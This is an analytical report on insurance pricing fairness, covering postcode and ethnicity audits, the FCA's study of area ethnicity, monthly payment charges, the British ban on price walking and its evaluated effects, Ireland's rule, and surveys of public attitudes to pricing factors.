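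Fabris and colleagues matched 18-year-olds with 32-year-olds who were otherwise the same. In 26% of cases, the company that gave the older driver the cheapest quote was missing from the younger driver's results. Missing companies also explained most of the largest gaps between women's and men's cheapest quotes. Italian law requires insurers to offer compulsory cover to every driver, so the companies may still have been willing to insure these people if approached directly, but someone who relied on the comparison website would not have known that.

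### Quotes by area in Britain

British audits of car-insurance quotes have mostly tested the effect of postcode. For *Driving up costs*, published in July 2024, Evans and Davies of the University of Bristol collected over 1,000 quotes for a single 40-year-old woman with a five-year-old hatchback, varying where she lived. Her quotes were 29% to 48% (£234 to £314 a year) higher in the most deprived areas than in wealthier ones. Paying monthly could add up to 40%, or £384.

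Quotes in more ethnically diverse areas were about 20% higher, or £180, even among areas with broadly similar crime, collisions and deprivation. This comparison rules out some explanations based on risk, but only those for which the researchers had public data. Insurers also know what they have paid in claims in each area, including for injuries and local repairs, so the £180 could be extra margin or reflect costs that outsiders can't see.

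*Driving Change* (Deegan, 2025) puts the corresponding unexplained increase for deprived areas at 15% to 20%. It is a position paper for Fair By Design, the campaign group that commissioned the Bristol study. A member of the group's panel of people with experience of poverty says her premium had risen each time she moved in the past two years, though she had never moved more than five minutes away. One insurer blamed car thefts in the area, and the next blamed her new neighbours' expensive cars.

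Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with debt and consumer problems, also collected quotes, using eight postcodes across England (Cook and Mendes da Costa, 2023, *What to do about discriminatory pricing?*). Quotes were at least £280 higher in every area tested with a high proportion of Black and South Asian residents than in largely white areas. The charity says that crime, population density and deprivation could not account for the gap, but eight postcodes are very few for ruling out those explanations. If the diverse areas are also more crowded and have more crime, there may be no two postcodes that differ only in ethnicity.

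### What people in debt report spending

The charity also analysed the income and spending details that 25,140 people gave when they came to it for debt advice in 2021. People of colour reported spending £250 more a year on car insurance than white people. Differences in age, gender and income did not explain the gap.

Unlike an audit, this design uses data on what real people spend and on each person's own ethnicity. It is much weaker evidence of how an insurer would treat two identical drivers. Someone may spend more because they have a more expensive car, fuller cover, past claims or interest to pay on instalments. People seeking debt advice are also not typical of drivers in general. The charity repeated the exercise in 2024 with 20,495 people and found a gap of £307 after adjusting for gender, age, income and disability, but again had no data on claims or location.

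Citizens Advice did not accuse insurers of asking about ethnicity. Mendes da Costa told Auto Express that their pricing was not direct discrimination, because insurers typically judge risk by postcodes and similar factors. He complained that nobody outside the industry knew what explained the postcode prices. In 2023 he and Cook asked the FCA to investigate using area data, which it later did.

### The FCA's reply

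In December 2025 the regulator published *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by Barakov, Barrett and four other staff members. They started with 12.6 million records from 2019 to early 2024, supplied by insurers with 57% of the market, and kept about 6.1 million after removing cancelled policies, multi-car policies and records with missing data. For each policy they had the price paid and the insurer's estimate of the claims it would lead to.

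Insurers told the FCA that they don't collect data on ethnicity, so the researchers used the 2021 census. They matched each postcode to a small area of 1,000 to 3,000 residents and recorded the share from Asian, Black, mixed and other minority ethnic backgrounds. They then fitted a model of this form:

$$\ln P_i=\beta_0+\beta_1\ln C_i+\beta_2 s_{a}+\text{other terms}+u_a$$

$P_i$ is the price of policy $i$, $C_i$ is the insurer's expected claims cost, and $s_a$ is the minority ethnic share in area $a$. The other terms cover the customer's age group, years with the insurer, automatic renewal, the insurer and type of policy, and whether the area is urban or rural. $u_a$ accounts for other differences between areas that the researchers couldn't measure.

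Premiums were much higher in ethnically diverse areas, but so were expected claims, and adjusting for those claims removed most of the difference. In Luton, where 43% of residents are from minority ethnic backgrounds, the adjustment reduced the gap from almost £300 to £28.

| Place | Minority ethnic share | Average premium | Difference left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
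| Milton Keynes | 19% | £455 | £12 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| Bristol | 22% | £515 | £14 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

Barakov and colleagues suggest that the remainder could reflect operating costs, risks missing from the insurers' estimates, or an extra charge for uncertainty where an insurer has few customers. They can't be certain because they did not have the full pricing models. The government's Motor Insurance Taskforce then decided to take no action on insurers' pricing models for now.

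The FCA's evidence on risk is far better than that of any of the British audits because it had each insurer's cost estimate for each policy, while the Bristol researchers could only compare areas with similar published crime figures. If the insurers' estimates are roughly right, extra margin is unlikely to account for most of the £300.

The £28 itself is less secure. The model's results appear in *Annexes for Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, where $\beta_2$ is 0.178. This means that an area where everyone is from a minority ethnic background would have premiums about 19% higher than an all-white area with the same expected claims and other characteristics. Applied to Luton's 43% share and £627 premium, it implies a difference of about £46:

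$$627\times\left(1-e^{-0.178\times0.43}\right)\approx 46$$

The same calculation gives the published figure of £4 for Ipswich, but about £50 for West London, where the published figure is £24. The researchers don't explain the discrepancy. In another version of the model, the link between ethnicity and price was about ten percentage points weaker in urban areas than in rural ones, so £46 may be too high for Luton. Either figure is a small part of £300.

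### How far the adjustment can be trusted

Area data can't show which drivers pay the extra £28. Every driver in Luton might pay it, or white drivers might pay nothing extra while minority ethnic drivers pay about £65 each, which would give the same average if minority ethnic drivers held 43% of the policies. The data also under-represent diverse areas. If policyholders matched the ethnic mix of their areas, 12.4% of them would be from minority ethnic backgrounds, compared with 18.3% of the population. Lower car ownership and the choice of insurers in the sample may each explain some of the gap.

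A study of policies sold leaves out people who couldn't afford any of their quotes, including anyone who gave up driving as a result. An FCA survey found that between 2022 and 2024, the share of adults with motor insurance fell by six percentage points among Asian people and by eight among people of mixed ethnicity, though high prices may not be the reason.

Some of the adjustments may also hide part of the price difference between areas. Comparing customers of the same insurer can show whether that insurer treats areas alike, but it misses differences in which insurers are available. If the cheapest insurers rarely quoted in diverse areas, as one Italian company rarely did in Naples, drivers there would pay more because they had to use expensive insurers. The model would count that extra cost as an effect of the insurer, not of the area's ethnic mix.

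#### Expected claims and actual claims

The main weakness is that the insurers supplied the measure of risk. For example, drivers in two areas might each cost £300 a year in claims, while an insurer's model predicts £300 in one area and £360 in the other. After adding £100 for expenses and profit, the insurer would charge £400 and £460. An analyst who adjusts for the insurer's prediction would conclude that risk explains the whole £60 difference, even though it comes from the model's error.

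Barakov and colleagues knew about this problem and tried to run their model with actual claims instead, but couldn't because 53% of the values were missing or zero. They say that standard regression methods don't work on such data, though insurers get around this by modelling claim frequency and severity separately. The more serious obstacle was that the researchers often couldn't tell a driver who had made no claim from one whose claim was missing from the records.

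The 47% of policies with some other value are also puzzling, because far fewer policies should involve a claim in any one year. The researchers acknowledge that insurers may have interpreted the request for claims data differently.

They compared average expected and actual claims across areas, without the full set of adjustments. Insurers' estimates exceeded recorded costs by an average of about £124 a policy, possibly because some claims were still unsettled or some insurers had included other expenses. If insurers exaggerated the risk in diverse areas, this excess should grow with the minority ethnic share. It was broadly constant across the least diverse 90% of areas and slightly larger in the most diverse tenth, mainly because of a few extreme values. As a percentage of expected claims, it was smaller in more diverse areas.

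That is reasonable evidence against a large, general bias in the insurers' estimates, but it is weakest for the most diverse tenth of areas, where at least 48.5% of residents are from minority ethnic backgrounds. These areas matter most because, if all the areas have similar populations, more than a quarter of the minority ethnic population of England and Wales lives in them.

The researchers also repeated the comparison using only policies that had a payout. Actual claims then rose faster than expected claims as areas became more diverse, which they read as consistent with the higher premiums. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because expected claims cost already allows for the chance that a driver won't claim, while the actual figures here leave out every policy without a payout.

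#### A fair estimate can still be a burden

Even if every estimate were accurate, the average driver in Luton would still face the £300. Barakov and colleagues give crime as an example of how the gap could arise. Minority ethnic people more often live in cities, which have more crime, and crime raises expected claims. Their study describes these patterns but doesn't establish what causes the difference in risk.

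Deegan objects that people can't control local crime, collisions or the number of uninsured drivers nearby. This is a moral argument, and it does not depend on insurers getting the risk wrong. Some of the evidence in *Driving Change* supports the insurers' account. According to Transport for London, people in the most deprived 30% of the capital's postcodes, who also pay more for car insurance, are almost twice as likely to be killed or injured on the roads as those in the least deprived 30%.

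Fair By Design does not want insurers to abandon risk-based pricing. Deegan asks for independent audits and for anonymised claims data showing what raises premiums in each postcode. She also suggests discounts for poorer households in high-risk areas, which the government could fund through taxation or a levy on other drivers.

### The poverty premium and monthly payments

The poverty premium is the extra amount that people on low incomes pay for the same product or service. *Paying more for less* (Evans and Davies, 2026) estimates this premium for several essential services, using a telephone survey of 1,040 households with incomes below 70% of the median after housing costs. The survey ran in December 2025 and January 2026.

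Of the low-income households with motor insurance, 44% lived in a deprived area, which added an estimated £153 a year to their costs, and 45% paid monthly, which added £71. The odds of paying monthly were more than three times as high for single parents as for single adults without children, after adjustment for other characteristics. They were five times as high for social renters as for people who owned their homes outright. Among policyholders, the odds of living in a deprived area were seven times as high for Asian respondents as for white respondents, and more than three times as high for Black respondents.

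The survey showed who lived in a deprived area but not how much more they paid. Evans and Davies estimated the difference using their earlier quotes and unpublished FCA figures, in which expected claims were 29% higher in the most deprived 40% of areas than in areas in the middle of the deprivation range. They assumed a cautious 22.5% increase in price, applied it to typical premiums for each age group, and raised the result by a quarter because some households have more than one car. This gave an estimated extra cost of £294 for customers under 25.

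The £153 measures a burden rather than an overcharge, since insurers attribute most or all of it to higher claims. The previous report put the figure at more than £230 in 2022. It fell mostly because the method changed from using quotes for one invented driver to using large industry datasets, so the fall isn't evidence that insurance has become cheaper in deprived areas.

Insurance Post's *Poverty premium adds £224 to motor insurance costs* gives the sum of the £153 and the £71 as the average extra cost for low-income motorists. Only households that live in a deprived area and also pay monthly face both costs. The two costs together average about £99 per policyholder across all the low-income policyholders in the survey.

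#### The charge for paying monthly

The monthly charge is harder to justify by driving risk, because it depends on how the customer pays. An insurer that accepts instalments is in effect lending money, or arranging for another company to lend it, and this has some costs. The dispute is about how far the charge exceeds those costs.

The FCA's 2026 study of these loans found that paying monthly adds about 10% to the average cost of motor insurance. The annual interest rate is higher than 10% because the driver repays the loan throughout the year. Suppose a £600 policy costs £660 in twelve monthly instalments of £55, with the first due immediately. The driver borrows £545 and owes less each month, so the annual interest rate is about 24%.

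The 10% average is far below the 40% that Evans and Davies reported in 2024, but their figure was the highest they found in quotes for an invented driver. Paying monthly costs younger people more extra in pounds because their premiums are higher. In the 2026 estimates, the extra cost ranges from £48 a year for people aged 60 and over to £181 for those aged 17 to 19.

The FCA found that average interest rates had fallen since 2022 and decided against a price cap. It examined whether an existing requirement, the Consumer Duty, could bring charges down by making firms assess whether customers get fair value. These assessments depend more on each firm's judgement, and on the FCA's willingness to challenge it, than a cap that set the same limit for every firm would have.

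Campaigners had asked for stronger measures. Before the decision, Deegan argued that instalment charges often exceed the cost of providing the service and that interest rates are high for loans with little credit risk, and she urged the FCA to act quickly and decisively. In *Campaigner calls for action to tackle the poverty premium*, she also pressed insurers to do more about monthly payments and postcode pricing. Her case on monthly payments is stronger, because lower interest rates would help people who can't pay upfront without requiring insurers to ignore differences in expected claims.

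## Insurers' records on loyalty pricing and the effect of banning it

Insurers' own records can show what happens to people who stay with one insurer for years, which a quote audit can't do because its drivers are always new customers. The FCA has collected such records before and after it banned price walking, the practice of raising the insurer's margin on a customer at each renewal.

### Margins by length of stay

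In September 2018 Citizens Advice made a formal complaint about loyalty pricing in five markets, including home insurance. The FCA began its market study of home and car insurance the next month. The policy records it used covered 2014 to 2018, with about 10 million observations for cars and nearly 7 million for homes. It also surveyed more than 10,000 customers online and matched some of their answers to their policies to compare what people paid with what they knew about insurance.

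For each policy it calculated a customer margin:

$$\text{customer margin}=\frac{\text{premium}-\text{expected claims cost}}{\text{premium}}$$

This margin, which has to cover the insurer's expenses as well as its profit, averaged 24% for car insurance and 38% for home insurance. After allowing for other differences between customers, such as age and automatic renewal, the FCA found that people who had stayed more than ten years paid a car-insurance margin about 25 percentage points higher than new customers. For home insurance the difference was 32 points. If a driver's expected claims are £240, for example, raising the margin by 25 points, from 15% to 40%, raises the premium from £282 to £400.

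The FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies Technical Annex* (2025) repeats the study's finding that, for a typical level of risk, new customers paid an average of £285 for car insurance, while those who had stayed more than five years paid £370.

Insurers' margins on individual customers rose over the first five renewals, by less each time, and changed little after that. Insurers also charged higher margins to people they expected to renew. Those people tended to stay, so over the years they made up a growing share of the long-standing customers.

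### Six million people paying high prices

The FCA called a price "high" if it was at least 50% above the market average for the customer's risk. In 2018 about 2 million car-insurance customers and more than 4 million home-insurance customers paid high prices. If they had paid the average for their risk, they would have saved over £500 million on car insurance and £750 million on home insurance. The FCA's headline figures of 6 million people and £1.2 billion, or about £200 each, combine the two markets.

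The £1.2 billion is how much these customers paid above the average. A ban wouldn't necessarily save customers that much overall, because insurers would try to recover some of the money elsewhere. The £500 million comes to about £19 for each of the 27 million car policies sold in 2018. Car insurers in the sample made a profit of about £47 a policy, so they could have absorbed some of the loss, but the full amount would have been a large share of their profit.

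A single year's price can also mislead, since someone who paid a high price in 2018 may have had a discount in their first year. For some people the cheap and expensive years may well have evened out, but those who switched every year kept getting the discount without ever paying the higher renewal prices. Insurers said they competed hardest for the customers they expected to be most profitable, which would mean that people who later overpaid had received bigger first-year discounts. The FCA's initial analysis found little sign of this. Insurers earned much the same first-year margins on customers who knew less about insurance pricing as on similar customers who knew more.

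#### Who they were

Among customers paying high prices, nearly half of those with car insurance and about a quarter of those with home insurance had been with their insurer for less than four years. Price walking therefore explained only part of the high prices, especially in car insurance. Customers who had negotiated a discount paid a margin about 5 percentage points lower than before.

The FCA did not find that any of its four types of vulnerability was consistently more common among customers with high margins. It reported that one in three people paying high prices showed at least one sign of vulnerability, such as poor health, a recent bereavement or little ability to withstand a financial shock, but this figure means little without knowing how common such signs are among other customers. It found some evidence that vulnerable people paid more for home insurance, but none that they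 paid more for car insurance. People with incomes below £30,000 paid higher margins on combined buildings and contents cover, but the study reported no such pattern for car insurance.

Insurers earned higher margins on older customers mostly because those customers had stayed with them longer. Among customers who had stayed equally long, the FCA found no consistent evidence that older people paid more, but it found some signs that young drivers did.

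Lack of knowledge was more consistently linked to high margins, though the difference was small in car insurance. The FCA classed 57% of car-insurance customers as possibly unaware of how competitive their deal was, and up to 65% of those with high margins. But the possibly unaware customers' margins were only 1 percentage point higher on average, compared with 6 points in home insurance.

Only one firm charged a uniform margin across all its business, though a few others charged the same margin within a group of customers, such as everyone who bought through a particular partner. The FCA's list of business models includes niche insurers with flat margins and no discounts for new customers, so uniform pricing may have survived mainly outside the mass market. A large insurer that dropped its introductory discounts while its competitors kept theirs would have looked expensive on comparison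 websites.

### The rule since January 2022

A market-wide rule removes that disadvantage. The FCA confirmed its main findings in September 2020, and the ban took effect on 1 January 2022. The FCA's *ICOBS 6B Home insurance and motor insurance pricing* prohibits insurers from charging a renewing customer more than they would charge the same customer for the same policy if they were new.

Suppose two drivers each cost an insurer £480 a year. One stays with one insurer for four years, and the other switches every year between insurers with identical prices. Before the ban, each insurer charges £450 in the first year and adds £50 at every renewal.

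| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban, driver who stays | £450 | £500 | £550 | £600 | £2,100 |
| Before the ban, driver who switches | £450 | £450 | £450 | £450 | £1,800 |
| After the ban, either driver | £487.50 | £487.50 | £487.50 | £487.50 | £1,950 |

After the ban, an insurer can charge £600 in the fourth year only if it would also quote £600 to a matching new customer, who would probably buy elsewhere. It can't charge everyone £450, because it would lose £30 a year on each driver. If insurers charge both drivers £487.50 a year, they collect the same £3,900 as before. Over the four years, the driver who stays saves £150 and the one who switches pays £150 more.

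No longer having to switch partly offsets the second driver's loss. In the FCA's survey, people valued the time and effort of searching for and switching car insurance at about £42 a year, or £126 for the three switches in the example. Insurers would also spend less on advertising and referral fees, and the FCA expected competition to turn some of those savings into lower average prices.

The details of the rule close several obvious loopholes:

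- Discounts, cashback, shopping vouchers and free months for new customers all count towards the new-customer price. Toys, carbon offsetting and a chance to win back the premium don't.
- The limit also applies to add-ons and to the interest rate for paying monthly.
- If an insurer no longer sells a customer's policy, it must use the price of the closest match it still sells, adjusted fairly for differences in cover.
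- An insurer shouldn't move existing customers to another company in its group, or to a superficially different policy, if the main effect is to raise their price.

When comparing a renewal price with the new-customer price, an insurer must use the channel through which the customer first bought the policy, and each price comparison website counts as a separate channel. Someone who first bought through an expensive channel may therefore find the same insurer cheaper elsewhere. According to Aviva's *What are the new FCA regulations about?*, the insurer usually compares the two prices 30 days before the policy ends, so a quote obtained later can be different.

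### Unequal margins that remain legal

The rule still allows insurers to price by risk. A driver who has an accident can face a higher renewal price, as long as a new customer with the same record would too. Insurers may charge existing customers less than new ones for any reason, including loyalty. They may also give a discount to someone who rings to negotiate, so people who haggle can still pay less than those who don't.

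Insurers can also take different margins from different new customers. The FCA's *General Insurance Pricing Practices Q&As on the published rules*, last updated in January 2023, gives the example of one group paying the risk price plus 20% and another paying it plus 25%. With a risk price of £400, the first group pays £480 and the second £500. At renewal, the insurer may not charge either group a higher mark-up than it would charge a matching new customer.

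Under this rule, average margins can still be higher on customers who have stayed longer. Suppose 1,000 people from each group buy a policy, and each year 50% of the first group and 80% of the second renew.

| Renewals so far | Customers left at 20% | Customers left at 25% | Average mark-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 22.5% |
| 1 | 500 | 800 | 23.1% |
| 5 | 31 | 328 | 24.6% |

Customers who paid the higher mark-up from the start make up a growing share of those who stay, even though the insurer hasn't raised anyone's mark-up.

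This might happen by chance, or the insurer may have intended it. The FCA's answers allow an insurer to take a lower first-year margin from customers it expects to leave soon. An insurer with a good retention model could therefore charge more, from the first quote, to customers it expects to stay, as long as it didn't increase the mark-up later. Competition limits this more than it limited price walking, because people buying a new policy are more likely to compare prices than people whose policies renew automatically. Competition gives less protection to new customers who get only one quote.

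### Average prices before and after the ban

In *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, FCA economists Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) assessed the ban by comparing policies sold from 2019 to 2021 with those sold from 2022 to March 2024. They used a second set of records, from 16 home insurers and 13 car insurers. The prices below are not adjusted for inflation.

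| Average price | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 | +£45.72 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 | −£0.49 |
| Gap: existing customers pay more | £95.38 | £49.17 | −£46.21 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 | +£111.14 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 | +£22.71 |
| Gap: new customers pay more | £20.76 | £109.19 | +£88.43 |

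The gap between what new and existing customers paid for home insurance roughly halved, almost entirely because new customers paid more. Existing customers' average price barely changed in pounds, so it fell in real terms because inflation was high.

In motor insurance, the price gap between new and existing customers became five times as wide, which Chan and colleagues count as a success. They reason that existing customers cost less to insure, partly because they have more driving experience on average. Suppose a new customer has expected claims of £400 and an existing one £300, and both pay £450. The insurer's margin over expected claims is £50 on the new customer and £150 on the existing one. If it instead charges each a margin of £100, the prices become £500 and £400. The price gap widens from zero to £100 because the insurer no longer charges the existing customer a higher margin.

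The argument is sound, but it could justify almost any increase for new customers. Another possible explanation is that repair costs rose sharply after 2021. Expected claims on car policies rose by 12% on average. If all prices had risen by the same percentage, the price gap between new and existing customers would have widened only to about £23. But new customers' average price rose by 24% and existing customers' by 5%, so general inflation can't explain much of the change. A shift towards riskier new customers could explain it, and average prices can't rule that out.

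Margins are a better test because they account for expected claims. Before the ban, average margins rose clearly with length of stay, and afterwards they still rose, but much less steeply. This supports the FCA's reading, with some reservations. Firms had to supply expected claims only from 2021, so the pre-ban comparison period is short, and several firms changed how they calculated those claims during the study. Chan and colleagues also don't give separate average expected claims for new and existing customers. Those figures would help show whether the £109 gap is too large, too small or about right.

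### How the FCA estimated the ban's effect

The ban can be treated as a natural experiment, in which an outside event affects some people more than others and researchers compare the outcomes. The FCA compared policies on which insurers had raised margins steeply with policies on which they had not, since the ban required a bigger change to the first group. It couldn't compare insurers under the ban with insurers outside it, because the ban covered the whole market.

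In the FCA annex, economists sorted policies into about 15,000 groups, each with the same insurer, broker, sales channel and type of cover. Within each group, they estimated how many points the margin rose for each extra year a customer had stayed, allowing for age, area and product. They called this the price-walking coefficient, $\hat\pi_g$, and replaced negative values with zero.

They then fitted this model to the prices of individual policies:

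$$P_i=\alpha_g+\tau_t+\beta\,\hat\pi_g\,\text{After}_i+\varepsilon_i$$

$P_i$ is the price of policy $i$, $\alpha_g$ allows for lasting differences between groups, and $\tau_t$ allows for anything that changed all prices in a given month, such as inflation. $\text{After}_i$ is 1 for policies that began after the ban and 0 for earlier ones, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the price the model doesn't explain. A negative $\beta$ means prices rose less, or fell more, in groups with steeper price walking.

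For motor insurance $\beta$ was −247.02. The last step multiplies it by the fall in the average price-walking coefficient:

$$-247.02\times0.0268\approx-£6.63$$

The 0.0268 doesn't appear in the annex, but it follows from the other figures there. It means the average yearly rise in margin shrank by about 2.7 percentage points.

The £6.63 saving is about 1.3% of the average motor price after the ban, with a 95% confidence interval of £0.68 to £12.59. Across 27.9 million policies, it comes to £185 million a year. Over ten years, with later savings discounted at 3.5% a year, the total is £1.6 billion, with a range of £163 million to £3.0 billion. Before the ban, the FCA had forecast savings of £2.5 billion for motor insurance and £4.2 billion for both markets. The forecast for both markets was £3.7 billion until the FCA corrected a coding error, according to its *General insurance pricing practices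 market study* page.

The ban had no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices overall. Chan and colleagues suggest that competition may be weaker in home insurance, where the ten largest insurers have about 80% of the market, compared with 65% in motor. They add that the effect may have been too small for their method to detect. Loyal home customers could still have gained at the expense of new ones without changing the average price.

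### How secure the £6.63 is

The estimate is fragile. It comes from a version of the model that excludes the highest and lowest 2.5% of prices. The annex reports four alternatives, and the effect on motor prices as a whole is not statistically significant in any of them.

| Version of the motor model | Estimate of $\beta$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | −247 | 113 |
| No extreme prices removed | −167 | 197 |
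| Only the highest 0.25% and lowest 0.25% removed | −210 | 163 |
| Added controls for the customer, car and policy | −157 | 159 |
| Simpler measure of price walking | −233 | 124 |

All five estimates are negative, which is somewhat reassuring. But the published range of £163 million to £3.0 billion reflects only the sampling error in the main version. According to the annex, the standard errors may also be too small, because they are calculated as if the price-walking coefficients were known rather than estimated.

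Before the ban, prices in the different groups moved in parallel, which supports the comparison. But 42% of policies in the groups with above-median price walking were sold through price comparison websites, compared with 5% in the other groups. If repair costs or competition affected website prices differently after 2021, the measured effect of the ban could include that difference. Many insurers had also changed their pricing before January 2022, which would tend to make the measured effect too small.

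Spillovers between insurers are a more serious problem. Suppose one insurer used to raise prices for renewing customers each year and another never did. After the ban, the first raises its average price by £40 and the second by £50, so the method would show a £10 saving from the ban. But perhaps both would have added only £35 without the ban, and the second added another £15 because its rival had stopped making cheap first-year offers. In that case the ban raised prices at both insurers, by £5 and £15. The FCA writes in its annex that it "cannot have full confidence" that such effects are absent. The £6.63 estimate is therefore better evidence that prices fell in some groups relative to others than that the average driver paid less.

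The annex's estimate for new motor customers is −614, compared with −320 for existing ones. New customers' prices apparently rose less in the groups where price walking had been steepest. This fits badly with the official explanation that the ban ended introductory discounts, which should have raised new customers' prices most in those groups. Competition on comparison websites might explain the result, but so might large increases by insurers that sold directly and had never walked their prices.

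The evidence that the ban reduced price walking is much stronger than the evidence that it made car insurance cheaper overall. Chan and colleagues can't tell who gained or lost, because their data describes policies rather than people's circumstances. The people who gained may include vulnerable customers who couldn't shop around and wealthy ones who didn't bother. Poor households that relied on first-year discounts may have lost, along with keen bargain hunters.

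### Thinner cover and new brands

Customers gain little from a lower price if the policy also covers less. Chan and colleagues found that average claims payouts held steady and that insurers included about the same range of features as before, but the compulsory excess on car policies, the part of a claim that the customer must pay, went up. They also cite figures from the comparison website Go.Compare showing that the number of basic "essentials" car policies almost tripled after the ban. A quarter of the firms in the FCA's sample didn't sell such policies, so the FCA's data may miss some of the change. Households were also short of money at the time, which could explain the demand for cheaper cover even if insurers weren't trying to avoid the rule.

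Two strategies could recreate price walking while keeping renewal prices at or below new-customer prices. In brand cycling, an insurer launches a brand at £450, attracts customers, and then raises the price to £550 for everyone. Few new customers then buy from that brand, but many existing ones stay. The insurer then relaunches another of its brands at £450. In tiered pricing, an insurer renames its existing policy "Gold" and offers new customers a cheaper "Bronze" version, so it can compete for them without cutting the price for existing customers. The FCA judges case by case whether such a strategy is legitimate. Chan and colleagues do not estimate how common either strategy is.

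Senior managers have had to confirm each year that their firm complies, and firms have to send the FCA prices broken down by how long customers have stayed. According to the evaluation, most of the breaches found were technical errors, such as a system failing to use a customer's updated details, and firms compensated those affected. In some groups of policies, margins still rose with length of stay after the researchers allowed for age and area. Firms generally satisfied supervisors that there was a valid reason, such as the changing mix of customers in the 20% and 25% example. A firm can therefore comply with the rule even if its long-standing customers pay a higher average margin than its other customers.

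Car-insurance customers switched about as often after the ban as before, with 39% leaving their insurer in 2020 and 40% in 2022. Newer customers left slightly more often and long-standing ones less often, as the FCA had predicted. Chan and colleagues still expect easier and less frequent switching to save around £1 billion over ten years, which seems optimistic given that the overall rate hardly changed.

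### Ireland's later starting point

Ireland also banned price walking in 2022 but still allows introductory discounts. The Central Bank of Ireland had examined 11 insurance providers, using almost 11 million policy records and a survey of 5,500 consumers, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Central Bank publishes final report on differential pricing*. Its *Differential Pricing Review* found that the longer customers stayed, the more they paid relative to their expected costs. Customers of nine years or more paid on average 14% more for car insurance and 32% more for home insurance, The Journal reported. The difference was also larger for home insurance in Britain.

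The Irish rule caps later renewal prices at the first renewal price, not at a new customer's price. Jennifer Carroll MacNeill, the minister responsible for insurance, described the rule this way in gov.ie's *Minister Carroll MacNeill welcomes the Central Bank’s Review of Differential Pricing Regulations*, which also says Ireland was the first EU country to introduce such a ban. In the earlier example, an insurer could charge £450 in the first year and £500 at the first renewal, but no more than £500 after that if nothing else changed. Under the British rule, it could charge no more than £450 at any renewal unless it also raised its new-customer price.

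The Irish approach addresses the insurers' best argument against a strict cap, that they can't afford introductory discounts if they can't recover the cost later. New home customers in Britain did pay £46 more on average after the ban. But the Irish rule protects loyal customers less. Someone who stays can still pay £50 more every year than someone who switches, and an insurer can make up for lost later increases by raising the price more at the first renewal. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Review of Differential Pricing Regulations* followed a 2021 promise to keep analysing the market.

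The EU has no equivalent EU-wide cap. In a 2023 statement on differential pricing, its insurance authority, EIOPA, treated unfair price walking as a problem for national supervisors to address, but did not object to pricing by risk. The statement guides supervisors but doesn't set a maximum renewal price.

In Australia, the financial regulator ASIC sued companies in the insurance group IAG in 2023 over what they told customers about loyalty discounts on home insurance. It alleged that they used a model of how likely customers were to renew, and raised some premiums before applying the promised discount. IAG denied misleading anyone. An increase of this kind can cancel out the discount. For example, if an insurer raises a £500 premium to £560 because it expects the customer to stay, then takes off a 10% loyalty discount, the customer pays £504, which is £4 more than with neither change. The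 British rule would prevent this if a matching new customer would pay £500, because it limits the renewal price itself, regardless of any advertised discount.

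## What people consider unfair when no protected trait is involved

Britain and Ireland have limited how much more insurers can charge loyal customers, although loyalty is not a protected trait. Customers also object to many other pricing factors that discrimination law usually doesn't cover, including credit scores, email addresses and house numbers. Their objections differ, and insurers have a good answer to only some of them.

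### Surveys of pricing factors

*Fairer insurance pricing* (2025), a report by the British consumer group Fairer Finance, examines what the public thinks of the factors insurers use. In its car-insurance survey, 85% of people thought it fair to use at-fault claims and 77% thought it fair to use driving experience, according to the group's announcement, *Insurance industry's data-driven pricing model faces public backlash*. But 72% thought it unfair to charge different rates by email address, 54% opposed using credit scores, and most people objected to using postcodes. Women were more likely than men to think it unfair to pay more because of their occupation (60% against 46%).

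The announcement doesn't give the number of people surveyed or the exact questions, and these details matter most when a result is as close to half as 54%. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points in a random sample of 1,000 but about 5 in a sample of 400, in which case the true figure could be below half. The announcement also describes this result both as opposition to using credit scores and as opposition to charging people more for a low one. Some people might dislike a surcharge for a bad score but accept a discount for a good one, even if the final prices were the same.

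*Discrimination and AI in Insurance* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey of 999 Dutch adults in more detail. The researchers recruited people from a paid online panel and excluded those who finished in under four minutes or failed both attention checks. People with the highest and lowest levels of education were under-represented. Respondents read that a car insurer predicts claims from information about the customer, then read one-sentence examples such as "The insurer determines the premium based on the postal code of the consumer." They rated the statement "I think this practice is fair" from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

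Only two factors scored above the midpoint of 3: driving behaviour recorded by a tracker in the car, and the car's top speed. The article may have mixed up top speed with the car's price, because respondents rated top speed an illogical basis for a premium and price the most logical one. Postcode, town size, car colour and house number all scored below the midpoint. So did a life-insurance discount for walking more than 10,000 steps a day, perhaps because some people can't walk that far or exercise in ways a step counter misses.

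People who found the practices more logical also found them fairer, and the logic scores accounted for 84% of the variation in fairness scores. Scores for whether customers could influence the premium accounted for 54%. Both calculations appear to compare each respondent's average scores, so they partly reflect some people's tendency to agree with most statements. Respondents, who were paid 75 cents for an eight-minute questionnaire, may also have taken "logical" and "fair" to mean much the same thing.

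A question about burglary insurance produced one of the most negative results, with an average fairness score of 1.78. Respondents read that an insurer charges more in neighbourhoods with more burglaries and that "This leads to poorer people paying higher premiums on average." The insurer is pricing only by risk, so many people evidently don't think a link to expected claims is enough to make a price fair. But the researchers didn't test the question without the sentence about poverty, so it is unclear how much of the hostility came from that sentence.

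People accept some unequal prices. *Discrimination grounds and personalised pricing* gives discounts for students, elderly people and loyal customers as familiar examples, but notes that consumers often resist other kinds of price discrimination.

### What opinion surveys can settle

Insurers and regulators can use a well-designed survey to learn which practices people dislike, roughly how many people dislike them, and where there is discontent that satisfaction figures don't show. The Chartered Insurance Institute's *Consumer satisfaction with insurance rises in latest public trust data* (2025) reported 85% overall satisfaction with insurers, but customers rated insurers much lower on fairness than on most other themes.

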